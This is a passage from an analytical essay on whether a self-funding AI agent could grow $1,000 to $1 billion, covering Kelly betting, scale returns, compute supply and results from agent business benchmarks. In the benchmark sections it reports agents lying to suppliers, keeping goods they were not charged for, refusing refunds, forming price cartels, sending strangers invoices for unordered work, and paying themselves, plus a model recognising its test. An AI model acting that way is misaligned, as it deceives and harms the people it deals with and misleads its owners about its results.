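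Servers inherited different levels of caution, which set how much rent they had to keep in reserve before copying. The researchers compared the more and less cautious halves of the fleet after day 200.

| | Less cautious | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Births per server per day, with income | 0.0294 | 0.0198 |
| Deaths per server per day, without income | 0.0066 | 0.0088 |

The less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster and died slightly less often. Caution appears to have slowed growth without making the servers safer, probably because the pauses were too short to harm servers with small reserves. In Kelly's terms, the bet was so favourable that the best share to reinvest was close to everything. The death rates come from one run, so the small difference between them could be chance.

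The test's income was invented, so it doesn't show whether such a fleet would pay for itself. Income rose in proportion to the number of servers, as if there were always enough customers. To cover their rent, the servers would have to sell storage at about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times what commercial storage costs. The income cap also hid whatever would otherwise have limited the population. The test included no price rises or outages, either of which would have hit every server at once because they all ran the same program and rented from the same provider.

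### Choosing the deployed share

To choose what share of its money to deploy, an agent must estimate how often a cycle loses money. Suppose a good cycle returns 50%, as in the earlier payment examples, and a bad one loses all the money at work. If q is the chance of a bad cycle, the Kelly share is 1 − q − q/0.5, or 1 − 3q. The loss rates below are assumed, and the times are for three-day cycles.

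| Chance of losing the cycle's spending | Kelly share | Time for a million-fold | Time at half that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 102 days | 186 days |
| 1% | 97% | 116 days | 199 days |
| 5% | 85% | 172 days | 267 days |
| 10% | 70% | 9 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 40% | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 10% | 45 years | 60 years |

At a 20% chance of loss, the average return on each dollar spent is still 20%. An agent earning a steady 20% would need seven and a half months, so uncertainty alone more than quadruples the time. Limiting the loss helps most. If a bad cycle costs only half the money at work, an agent facing the same 20% chance of loss should reinvest its whole stake and would take about seven months.

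Halving the Kelly share adds about a third to the compounding time when the advantage is small, as with the 55% bet, and 70% or more when it is large. The delay is often worth accepting because the agent has to guess its chances of winning. On the 55% bet, an agent that believes it wins 60% of the time will stake 20% and not grow at all. If the true figure is 52.5%, staking 10% also produces no growth, but staking 5% still produces a million-fold gain in about 11,000 rounds. Overestimating the advantage is therefore worse than underestimating it by the same amount.

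AI agents have so far handled this badly. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave models from early 2026 a simulated season of English football betting with real odds and told them to maximize the long-run growth of their money. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, with the best losing 8%. Only three of 25 runs made a profit, and several ended in ruin. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task hard, but the agents could have kept nearly all their money by betting pennies, which the rules allowed. Grady and colleagues found that the models were poor at allowing for errors in their own estimates and at changing course when a strategy failed.

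An agent that halves its share also has to keep to the smaller share through losing streaks. *A Rational Risk Policy?* warns that people underestimate how long and deep normal losing streaks are. In 2,760 rounds of the 55% bet, the longest will typically be about nine rounds. A streak that long costs 61% of the stake at a 10% share and 37% at a 5% share.

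## Returns that change as the stake grows

An agent that sizes its bets well still has to find investments for a growing sum. Nearly all the paths above assume that $100 million earns the same percentage return as $1,000. Small errors in that assumption lengthen a million-fold path more than most other errors do.

### The scale exponent

Suppose an agent's profit depends on its stake K raised to some power:

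dK/dt = a · K^β

Here a is a constant and β is the scale exponent. If β is 1, the percentage return is the same at every size and the stake grows exponentially. If β is below 1, profit still rises with the stake, but by a smaller proportion. Doubling the stake multiplies profit by 2^β, which is 1.87 when β is 0.9, 1.74 when it is 0.8 and 1.41 when it is 0.5.

Moving the K terms to one side and integrating gives, for any β other than 1,

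K^(1−β) − K₀^(1−β) = (1−β) · a · t

Write g₀ for the growth rate at the start, which is a · K₀^(β−1), and M for the multiple the agent has to reach. The time it needs is then

T = (M^(1−β) − 1) / ((1−β) · g₀)

As β approaches 1, this becomes ln(M)/g₀, or 13.816/g₀ for a million-fold increase. The table uses an assumed starting growth rate of 0.693 a week, at which a stake with constant returns doubles every week.

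| Scale exponent | Time compared with constant returns | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a million-fold | Growth rate on reaching $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the same | 20 weeks | 69% a week |
| 0.9 | 2.2 times | 7% longer | 43 weeks | 17% a week |
| 0.8 | 5.4 times | 15% longer | 107 weeks | 4.4% a week |
| 0.5 | 145 times | 41% longer | 55 years | 3.6% a year |
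| 0 | 72,000 times | twice as long | 27,600 years | practically zero |

The second column doesn't depend on the opening growth rate. An agent that would need five years with constant returns needs 11 years at an exponent of 0.9 and 27 at 0.8.

Most of the delay comes in the later stages of growth. At an exponent of 0.5, the agent grows from $1,000 to $1 million in 88 weeks but then needs another 53 years to reach $1 billion.

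It is hard to tell from the first weeks which row an agent is in. After four weeks it would hold $16,000 with constant returns, $11,600 at an exponent of 0.9 and $9,100 at 0.8. A couple of lost payments could explain differences of that size, but the forecast times to reach $1 billion are 20, 43 and 107 weeks respectively.

Growth rates at two different sizes give an estimate of the exponent. If the stake grows at rate g₁ when it is K₁ and at rate g₂ when it is K₂, then

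β = 1 + ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(K₂/K₁)

An agent that grew 10% a week at $1,000 and 8% a week at $10,000 has an exponent of about 0.9. This estimate applies only between those two sizes, and the exponent may be different at $10 million.

### Exponential or linear

At an exponent of zero, the agent earns a fixed sum each week however much money it has. This happens when something other than money limits its income, such as a single customer who orders the same amount every week. Profits add up but don't compound, because they earn no further profits.

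Growth by a fixed amount and growth by a fixed percentage can look alike in a short record. In this invented example, one agent adds $330 every week and the other grows 20% every week.

| Week | Adds $330 a week | Grows 20% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,660 | $1,440 |
| 4 | $2,320 | $2,074 |
| 6 | $2,980 | $2,986 |
| 8 | $3,640 | $4,300 |

Both agents triple their money in the first six weeks, but the second reaches $1 billion in week 76, while the first takes 58,000 years. Someone who saw only the balances for weeks 0 and 6 would predict the same future for both.

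Growth is linear if the dollar gains stay constant and exponential if the percentage gains do. The first agent's percentage gain over each two weeks falls from 66% to 40%, 28% and 22%, while the second gains 44% every time. On a logarithmic chart, the second agent's balances form a straight line and the first agent's flatten. Any deposits by an owner have to be subtracted first, since they would make linear growth look steeper.

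Doubling an agent's stake is a better way to estimate its exponent than waiting for the stake to grow. The exponent is near zero at that size if weekly profit doesn't change, and near one if profit doubles.

### Why returns fall

A sensible agent with $1,000 takes the jobs that pay best for the compute they need. With $10,000, it has to take the next best jobs as well. In the formula, the return on the next dollar is β times the average return, so when the exponent β is 0.8, an agent that earns 50% on average earns only 40% on the next dollar.

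The exponent drops abruptly when a business runs out of customers. Suppose a market can yield at most $1 million of profit a week, and an agent that doubles its money every week enters it with $1,000. The agent reaches that limit after about ten and a half weeks, when it has $1.4 million. From then on its exponent is zero, and it needs another 19 years to collect $1 billion. It could move to other markets, but it probably chose the most profitable one first.

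**A large trader moves the price.** Financial markets offer the best measurements of falling returns. An investor who wants to buy a lot of shares splits the order into small pieces, but the pieces still push the price up. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the average change in price between the first piece and the last as

I(Q) = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the volume the market trades, σ is the volatility of the price and Y is a constant. An order four times as large therefore moves the price twice as far. Studies have found this pattern in shares, futures and options, in different regions and decades, although it is an approximation because the way a trader executes the order also matters. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo stock exchange, adds that for very small orders the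 impact is simply proportional to size.

The evidence extends to very large companies. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the square-root formula on about half a billion market events in Apple shares over 178 trading days. The formula fitted better than a linear or logarithmic one. The fitted constant was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, so an order for 1% of a day's volume would move the price by 3% to 7% of its normal daily swing. The data didn't identify who placed each order, so the large orders were reconstructed from anonymous trades.

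A short calculation shows what the formula does to compounding. Say an agent expects a share to rise by 0.5%, the share's daily volatility is 2% and Y is 1, all assumed. The average piece of its order costs two thirds of the full impact, so its profit is

0.005·Q − (2/3) · 0.02 · √(Q/V) · Q

This profit is largest when the order is 6.25% of the day's volume. In a share that trades $100 million a day, the best order is $6.25 million and the profit is about $10,400. Impact then cancels two thirds of the expected gain, and a bigger order would earn less in total. If selling had the same impact as buying, the best order would be a quarter of that size. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) notes that impact quickly becomes the main cost of trading as orders grow. An agent with $1 billion would have to spread its money over many shares and find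 a separate opportunity in each.

**A large buyer of compute pays more.** An agent with a small stake can rent the cheapest chips, but a buyer who has used up the cheap listings has to move on to more expensive ones. In November 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) listed H200s, a slightly newer version of the H100, at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, though some of that range reflects different configurations. Only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings were marked as available.

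If an agent earns $1.50 for each dollar of compute and its compute becomes 20% more expensive, it earns $1.25 per dollar and its return falls from 50% to 25%. A 50% price increase eliminates the return.

Big buyers can run into shortages as well as high prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in spring 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. At Sarı's median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100, 64 chips cost about $18,000 for three days. An agent that started with $1,000, earned 50% every three days and spent all its money on renting H100s would need 64 of them after about three weeks.

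### How much compute $1 billion rents

At Sarı's median price of $3.26 an hour for reserved H100s, $1 billion rents about 35,000 of them for a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of those were running. The rented chips would have been about 0.2% of the running stock.

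Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The uncertainty ranges for the totals mostly span a factor of two, but an error of that size would not make 35,000 chips a large share of the world's supply.

A year is too long a period to use for an agent on a fast path, which spends its whole stake every three days if its cycles last three days. The table shows how many H100s can be rented for a full cycle with $1 billion at different cycle lengths, assuming the agent spends everything on compute. The rows for shorter periods use the on-demand price. The last column assumes a current stock of 50 million, a rough figure based on Epoch AI's finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

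| Length of a cycle | H100s in use | Share of the stock running at the end of 2025 | Share of a stock of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 45 days | 236,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 days | 3.5 million | 22% | 7% |
| 1 day | 10.6 million | 66% | 21% |

The three-day agent would need about twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would have to add half of those chips within a few days. No provider has millions of idle chips, so the agent would have to outbid existing customers, which would raise the price of compute.

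In a recent deal on a comparable scale, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. If the full $15 billion went to the first data centre, the price would be $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour. The actual price is lower, by an amount that depends on how much capacity the second one provides.

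Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a chip supply chain that grows only as fast as its slowest part. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most complex machines for printing chips. The capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. An agent that already used a large share of the world's chips could not keep growing much faster than that, and at that rate growing a million-fold would take 15 years.

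An agent can avoid this limit by earning more from each chip. It could charge more per hour of compute, but then it would need customers who pay billions of dollars for its work every few days.

### Why returns may rise

The strongest argument for an exponent above 1 is that an AI model is expensive to train, but once it exists its owner can run any number of copies. Epoch AI notes that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

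Its argument has two assumptions. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on inference. Doubling I with the same model doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Output is therefore I times something that depends only on T. The second assumption is that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. Dividing training compute by x while multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output unchanged, for some positive constant c. Setting x equal to T, so that training compute becomes 1, gives

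output ∝ I · T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with considerable uncertainty. If so, doubling the chips would quadruple output, which is a scale exponent of 2.

With an exponent β above 1, growth speeds up as the stake grows, and the formula reaches infinity at time 1/((β−1)·g₀) after the start. An agent that starts at a weekly doubling rate would reach $1 billion in 10.8 weeks at an exponent of 1.1, and in a week and a half at 2. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 shortens the time by about nine weeks, while lowering it from 1 to 0.9 adds 23, so uncertainty about the exponent lengthens the average forecast.

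Epoch AI also works through a toy economy in which AIs make computer chips and put all of them back to work. A share q of the chip stock K trains models and the rest runs them:

dK/dt = (1−q) · K · T^c
dT/dt = q · K

These equations have an exact solution when c is 1, q is one half, and K and T both start at 1. K first doubles after 1.05 units of time and has grown a million-fold after 3.14. If K had kept growing at its initial rate of 50% per unit, it would have taken 27.6 units to grow a million-fold.

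Epoch AI says the model makes unrealistic assumptions, including that chips never wear out. The trade between training and inference usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, and at some point further training stops improving performance on a given task. The argument therefore supports increasing returns for some number of doublings. It also leaves out the effect of rising output on prices. For an agent selling its work, this is the same problem as having a limited number of customers.

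The increasing returns go to whoever pays for the training. A small agent that rents a model or pays token fees buys only inference, so doubling its spending only doubles its output. It could train its own models once it had enough money, and $1 billion would rent 35,000 H100s for a year, which is comparable to the fleets Epoch AI mentions. But by then the agent would already have grown a million-fold. Distillation, which trains a small, cheap model on the answers of a better one, gives a smaller version of the same benefit much earlier.

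Other effects raise returns at particular sizes, such as discounts for large commitments. In Sarı's data, B300s cost $5.02 an hour reserved and $9.32 on demand, although the two prices come from different groups of providers. The largest deals are unaffordable for most of the growth from thousands to billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis describes four- to five-year contracts that start at around 24,000 GPUs, and renting 24,000 B300s for a year at Sarı's reserved price costs about $1.06 billion.

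Skills can also spread at almost no cost. One copy can spend $500 working out how to do a type of job with 10% less compute, then pass the method to every other copy. An agent that spends $1,000 a week on compute for those jobs recovers the $500 in five weeks, and one that spends $100,000 a week recovers it in a few hours. Some customers give work only to suppliers large enough to handle all of it, so an agent might find better-paid jobs at $10 million than at $1 million. A discount or a contract of this kind raises returns once, at the size where it becomes available. The exponent would stay above 1 only if others became available at every larger size.

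For an agent that sells its work and rents its models, an exponent somewhat below 1 seems the safer assumption. Every seller runs into limits on good jobs, customers and cheap chips, while the large gains from training go mainly to companies that already have billions. Small stakes are a partial exception, since fixed costs take up a smaller share of $10,000 than of $1,000.

### Better models and more money

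An agent can also raise its income by switching to a better model, which requires no stake. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

Suppose an agent has one-week cycles, reinvests everything, and starts with a return of 5% per cycle. Every 13 weeks a better model raises the return by half. A second agent gets the same models but spends a fixed $1,000 a week, and its owner takes the profit.

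| Weeks | Return per cycle | Reinvesting agent's stake at the end | Fixed-budget agent's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 5% | $1,900 | $50 |
| 14–26 | 7.5% | $4,800 | $75 |
| 27–39 | 11.3% | $19,300 | $113 |
| 40–52 | 16.9% | $147,000 | $169 |
| 53–65 | 25.3% | $2.8 million | $253 |
| 66–78 | 38% | $181 million | $380 |
| 79–82 | 57% | $1 billion | $570 |

The reinvesting agent reaches $1 billion in 82 weeks, compared with 283 weeks if its return had stayed at 5%. The fixed-budget agent makes about $15,800 over the same period, but its weekly profit doubles about every five months, so a chart of that profit would look like compounding. One study of AI models attacking smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, found that the amount they could take doubled every 1.3 months. That growth also came from newer models rather than a growing stake.

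The effects of reinvestment and better models on growth are easy to test separately, by giving an agent more money with the same model or a newer model with the same money, respectively.

An early start gives little advantage because newcomers can use better models too. In the example, an agent that began with $1,000 in week 40, 39 weeks after the first agent, would reach $1 billion less than seven weeks after the first agent did. The first agent's stake grew only 19-fold in those 39 weeks, and at the later returns a new agent's stake can grow that much quickly.

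Improvement can also rescue an agent with falling returns. If the constant a in the growth equation rises continuously at a rate h, and the path would take a time T₀ without any improvement, it takes

T = ln(1 + h·T₀) / h

The logarithm shortens long paths far more than short ones. The table again starts from a weekly doubling rate and assumes that a doubles every six months.

| Scale exponent | No improvement | Returns double every six months |
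|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 0.8 | 107 weeks | 51 weeks |
| 0.5 | 55 years | 3.1 years |

The last row depends on more than three years of uninterrupted improvement, after which a dollar at any given stake size earns 78 times what it did at the start. If the improvement stopped after one year, the path would take 14 years. The last row also depends on the agent keeping the gains. When rivals adopt the same models and cut their prices, the value of a can stop rising even while the models keep improving.

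## What AI agents have earned so far

Many of the examples above assume that an agent earns 50% on its spending and gets the money back in three days. Researchers and start-ups have let AI models run dozens of simulated and real businesses since 2025, and we can check both figures against the results. The best models multiplied their money about thirty-fold in a year in simulation, but nearly every agent with a public result from using real money lost some of it.

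### A vending machine for one simulated year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses. It began with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that results varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot its orders or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered.

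Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make its bank balance as large as it can. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates and orders by email, sets prices, and moves stock from a storeroom to the vending machine. Card payments reach its account within a day, but it has to collect cash itself. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses this payment more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds.

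The table gives average final balances and the doubling times calculated from them. The score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. The inference costs come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Inference cost of one run | Doubling time | Doubling time after paying for inference |
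|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | | 72 days | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | 74 days | 75 days |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | 75 days | 75 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | | 81 days | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | 87 days | 88 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | | 91 days | |

A stake that doubled every 81 days, as Opus 5's did on average, would grow a million-fold in 4.4 years. But Opus 5's balance probably didn't double steadily. For that, the machine would have had to earn about $6 a day in the first 81 days and nearly $70 a day in the last 81, and such an elevenfold rise is unlikely for a machine that stood in the same place all year. More probably, the model spent some weeks finding good suppliers and then earned a fairly steady amount, which would make the growth closer to linear than exponential.

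Opus 5's profit averages $29 a day. At that rate, one machine would take about 94,000 years to earn $1 billion. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. A machine that earned that much every year would still need about 16,000 years.

The return on each order of stock can still be high. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda. If the soda sold for an assumed $3, the return was 122%, and an agent that could keep reinvesting at that rate would multiply its money a million-fold in about 17 cycles. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, paid 40% more than other models for the same goods, 新智元 reports. If the soda cost 40% more, or $1.89, the return would fall to 59% and the same growth would take about 30 cycles.

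The agent can't earn either return on its whole balance, because a machine holds only so many sodas. If the machine holds $300 of stock (an assumed figure) and the agent has $11,000 in the bank, less than 3% of the agent's money is invested and the rest sits idle.

### More machines

An agent could compound its earnings by opening more machines. Opus 5's $29 a day is 5.9% of its $500 starting balance. If it could open another equally profitable machine with every $500 it earned, its money would double every 12 days and grow a million-fold in about eight months. Forecasts based on the same test result therefore range from eight months to 4.4 years to 94,000 years, depending on what the agent does with its profits.

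The simulation can't show which is right because it contains only one machine. The eight-month forecast ends with a million machines, each selling as much as the original. It also assumes the machines are free, because the simulated agent pays only the daily fee.

In Andon Labs' second test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. Over four games against each other, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average balance of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three had done better alone, and the drop was a quarter for Grok and 27% for GPT-6 Sol.

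These games allow a rough estimate of the scale exponent. If each model began with $500, as in the solo test, the three machines together made a profit of $25,054. A single machine run by one of the same models made $10,900 on average. Tripling the number of machines therefore multiplied profit by 2.3, an exponent of about 0.76. This is probably too low for an agent that expands sensibly, because rival owners compete on price, while a single owner would not undercut its own machines or put them all in one place. The estimate applies better to many agents that all have the same idea.

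Some of the simulated profit also came from conduct that would put a real business at risk of losing its suppliers and its payment account. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds. In earlier arena games, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels every time.

### Who pays for the inference

The final balances in Vending-Bench 2 may not include the cost of running the model. Andon Labs charts that cost separately, using each provider's token prices without the discounts for text already processed. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists a cost of $100 per million output tokens among the model's instructions. Andon Labs counts 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, so the cost would total $6,000 to $10,000 if all of them were charged.

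That is far more than the actual bills of $104 to $810. The token count probably includes text that the model reads again at each step, since GPT-6 Sol's bill would otherwise come to less than $2 per million output tokens. The last column of the table subtracts the actual bill from the final balance. If the simulated business has already paid for some tokens, this subtraction counts their cost twice and slightly understates the agents' results.

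Subtracting the cost of inference hardly matters in a successful year, but it matters much more at the start, because GPT-6 Astra's $810 bill is more than its whole opening balance. Spread evenly over the year, the bill adds $2.22 a day to the $2 site fee, so a model that sold nothing would run out of money in 118 days instead of 250. GPT-6 Sol's inference costs only 28 cents a day and would barely change the outcome.

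Cost per run varies far more between models than score does. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of Astra's balance at about an eighth of the cost. Opus 5.5 cost more than four times as much as GPT-6 Sol and earned a third less. An agent choosing a model to run its own business would learn more from each model's profit after inference costs than from the ranking.

### A simulated company with more money

Other simulations start with more money, so they test a later stage of the growth from thousands to billions. In one, twelve AI models each ran a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000. BestHub's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. Seven of the twelve models lost money, and several went bankrupt.

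Opus 4.6 multiplied its money by 6.35, which is one doubling every 137 days. At that rate, a million-fold increase would take 7.5 years. The same model doubled its money every 91 days in the vending business, but from a starting sum 400 times smaller. The two businesses are too different for this comparison to show whether returns fall as capital grows.

Choosing the best of twelve models also overstates the return someone could have expected in advance. Someone who picked one of the twelve at random would have been more likely to lose money than to make any.

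A model can also work out how simulated customers respond to price and exploit this for the rest of the year. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, base sales and a sensitivity to price. Knowing this did not help it much. It suspected that suppliers and customers were part of a trap, so it placed small orders and missed wholesale discounts, though Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor score.

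### Shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It ordered from wholesalers and was told it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the model into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had learned a lot from how close the model came to success.

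Another kiosk, in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, started with $1,000. One Claude agent ran it and another acted as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

The customers in both shops were colleagues who knew that an AI was in charge and enjoyed testing it, which made them harder to serve than ordinary shoppers. They were also on the premises every day, so the agents never had to find them. An agent that sells to strangers has easier customers but has to find them, so neither shop is much of a guide to its income.

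Andon Labs has since put a Claude agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month. Observer gives no profit figure, and the founders say they are studying what the agent can handle rather than pursuing retail margins.

If the rent comes out of the $100,000, it would use up the whole sum in just over 13 months. The shop has to earn 7.5% a month on its stake to cover the rent, and more to cover two salaries. Without those bills, a stake growing 7.5% a month would more than double in a year.

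### Three days and a bank account

Bottleneck Labs has run shorter tests with real money and more freedom. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. It had a computer, an email address, $350 and no token limit. It ended with $250.50 left, and the app had gained five users but no new revenue.

The agent spent $99.50, all on paying people to test the app. It changed the product's price six times in the last twelve hours and eventually made the product free. Bot detectors kept it off the sites where it wanted to advertise, and a memory problem it never noticed stopped its computer for three hours.

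Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The remaining $347 or so presumably went to inference, at about $14 an hour. If the agent had paid for its own inference, it would have spent nearly its entire stake within a day.

The company then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours, with the instruction to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives these results for all seven together:

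- The bank balances fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20.
- Inference cost about $2,800.
- The agents had 11 genuine visitors and no users.
- Revenue was zero, apart from $5 that one agent, running on Grok 4.5, paid itself.

Inference cost about $400 per agent, so $300 would have run out after about 54 of the 72 hours even with no other spending. The average was about $5.56 an hour, several times the cost of the cheap model in the earlier examples, even though most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the test. One slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

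The agents also invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work that nobody had ordered. No money had arrived, and the recipients were complaining. Bottleneck Labs cancelled every invoice and stopped the two agents responsible. Counting those invoices as sales would have made the test look like a nearly sixfold return on $2,100 in three days.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is larger, with fifteen businesses that AI models invented and ran in the real world. All fifteen lost money, a total of $2,742. Each had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a digest with AI-written summaries. The digest's average losses per model match the figures for the individual businesses on Andon Labs' page.

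| Company whose model ran the businesses | Businesses | Sales | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

OpenAI's model lost the least because it spent nothing on advertising and sold nothing. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every model. Anthropic's model, Claude Fable 5.2, made nearly all the sales, with revenue of $698 according to SnipVote. If the loss figure covers all its costs, it spent $1,711, for a return of −59%.

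It is unclear whether the losses include inference. At Bottleneck Labs' average of $5.56 an hour, 77 hours of inference would cost $428 per business, more than twice the average loss of $183. If Andon Labs left inference out, the true losses were much larger.

Three-day tests can check claims of very fast growth but are too short to rule out slower growth. A business that finds its customers by reputation could easily need months to make a profit. An agent that doubles its money every three months would have grown it by only 2% in 72 hours, which is too little to notice among set-up costs. But growing $1,000 to $1 billion in 30 days requires doubling the money every day and a half, so an agent capable of it would have quadrupled its money during these tests, and none came close.

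### A return of six per cent

The clearest case in which an agent's income exceeded its inference cost comes from a simulation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently published smart contracts for ways to extract money, without taking any real funds. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

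That leaves a profit of $218, a return of 6.3%. An agent that could earn that return on its whole stake every round would need 227 rounds to multiply its money a million-fold. At one round a day, that would take seven and a half months.

The agent's return came from two flaws. The larger was worth about $2,500, and without it the agent would have lost two thirds of its spending. Without the smaller one, it would have lost 28%. If flaws of equal value turn up at random at this rate, an identical search would find none 14% of the time and at most one 41% of the time. The Kelly share, the fraction of capital to stake for the fastest long-run growth, is about 12% for such a gamble. An agent that staked this much each round would need roughly 3,800 rounds to turn thousands of dollars into billions.

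The agent could not run these searches daily either. The contracts it searched had appeared over six months, and searching them again the next day would cost the same and probably find little. With one new set of contracts every six months, the profit is about $436 a year, and investing more money would not increase it. Other people were also looking for flaws. Four days after the agent discovered the smaller flaw, somebody used it to take about $1,000, and an anonymous researcher secured the money exposed by the other flaw.

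Xiao and colleagues also estimate that three models could have taken a much larger sum, $4.6 million, from contracts that people had already attacked. Two of the contracts account for 92% of that money. They point out that this kind of test cannot measure profit, because it leaves out the cost of searching contracts that can't be exploited.

Falling inference costs could quickly improve the return. Over four generations of Claude, the number of tokens needed for a successful attempt fell by 70%. If GPT-5's whole search had cost 70% less and found the same flaws, the return would have risen from 6% to about 250%. But most of the money went on contracts that yielded nothing, where the savings may be smaller. Searching would also become cheaper for everyone else looking for flaws.

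### Paid work

Most scenarios in which an AI agent supports itself involve selling work, but there is less evidence about profits from this than from other ways of earning. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when the benchmark launched in 2025. At that rate, an agent breaks even on a $200 job only if each attempt, including checking, costs no more than $5. Newer agents probably do better, and an agent could also avoid jobs it was likely to fail.

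There is even less data on agents that already have to cover their own costs. The dormant agents on iLands show only that some fail. One agent reportedly won $5 in prizes over 30 hours, but its inference would have come to $167 at the $5.56 an hour that Bottleneck Labs' agents cost.

### Implied returns

The table treats each test as one cycle and shows how long million-fold growth would take if the agent could repeat the result each cycle with all its money. The vending figures are net of inference costs. BestHub's figure for the start-up may not be, and it is unclear whether the results for the fifteen businesses are.

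| Test | Length of the cycle | Money at the start | Money at the end | Return | Time for a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, GPT-6 Astra | 1 year | $500 | $14,705 | 2,841% | 4.1 years |
| Simulated vending machine, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 year | $500 | $8,759 | 1,652% | 4.8 years |
| Simulated start-up, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 year | $200,000 | $1.27 million | 535% | 7.5 years |
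| Simulated contract search, GPT-5 | one search | $3,476 | $3,694 | 6.3% | 227 searches |
| Fifteen real businesses, three models | 77 hours | $15,000 | $12,258 | −18% | never |
| Seven real businesses, seven models | 72 hours | $2,100 | −$1,060 | −150% | never |
| One real business, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 hours | $350 | −$97 | −128% | never |

A return below −100% means the agent would have ended up in debt, because its inference cost more than the money it had. In practice, a self-funding agent would have stopped when its money ran out.

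No test in the table measured an agent earning 50% every three days from outside customers over several cycles. The simulated vending machine comes closest on the return from a single order, but its best yearly growth is only about 3% every three days. The standard example's 102-day forecast therefore has no measured precedent. The rows with positive returns don't support a forecast of four or five years either, since continuing to grow at any of those rates would require a business that could absorb unlimited money.

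### What newer models changed

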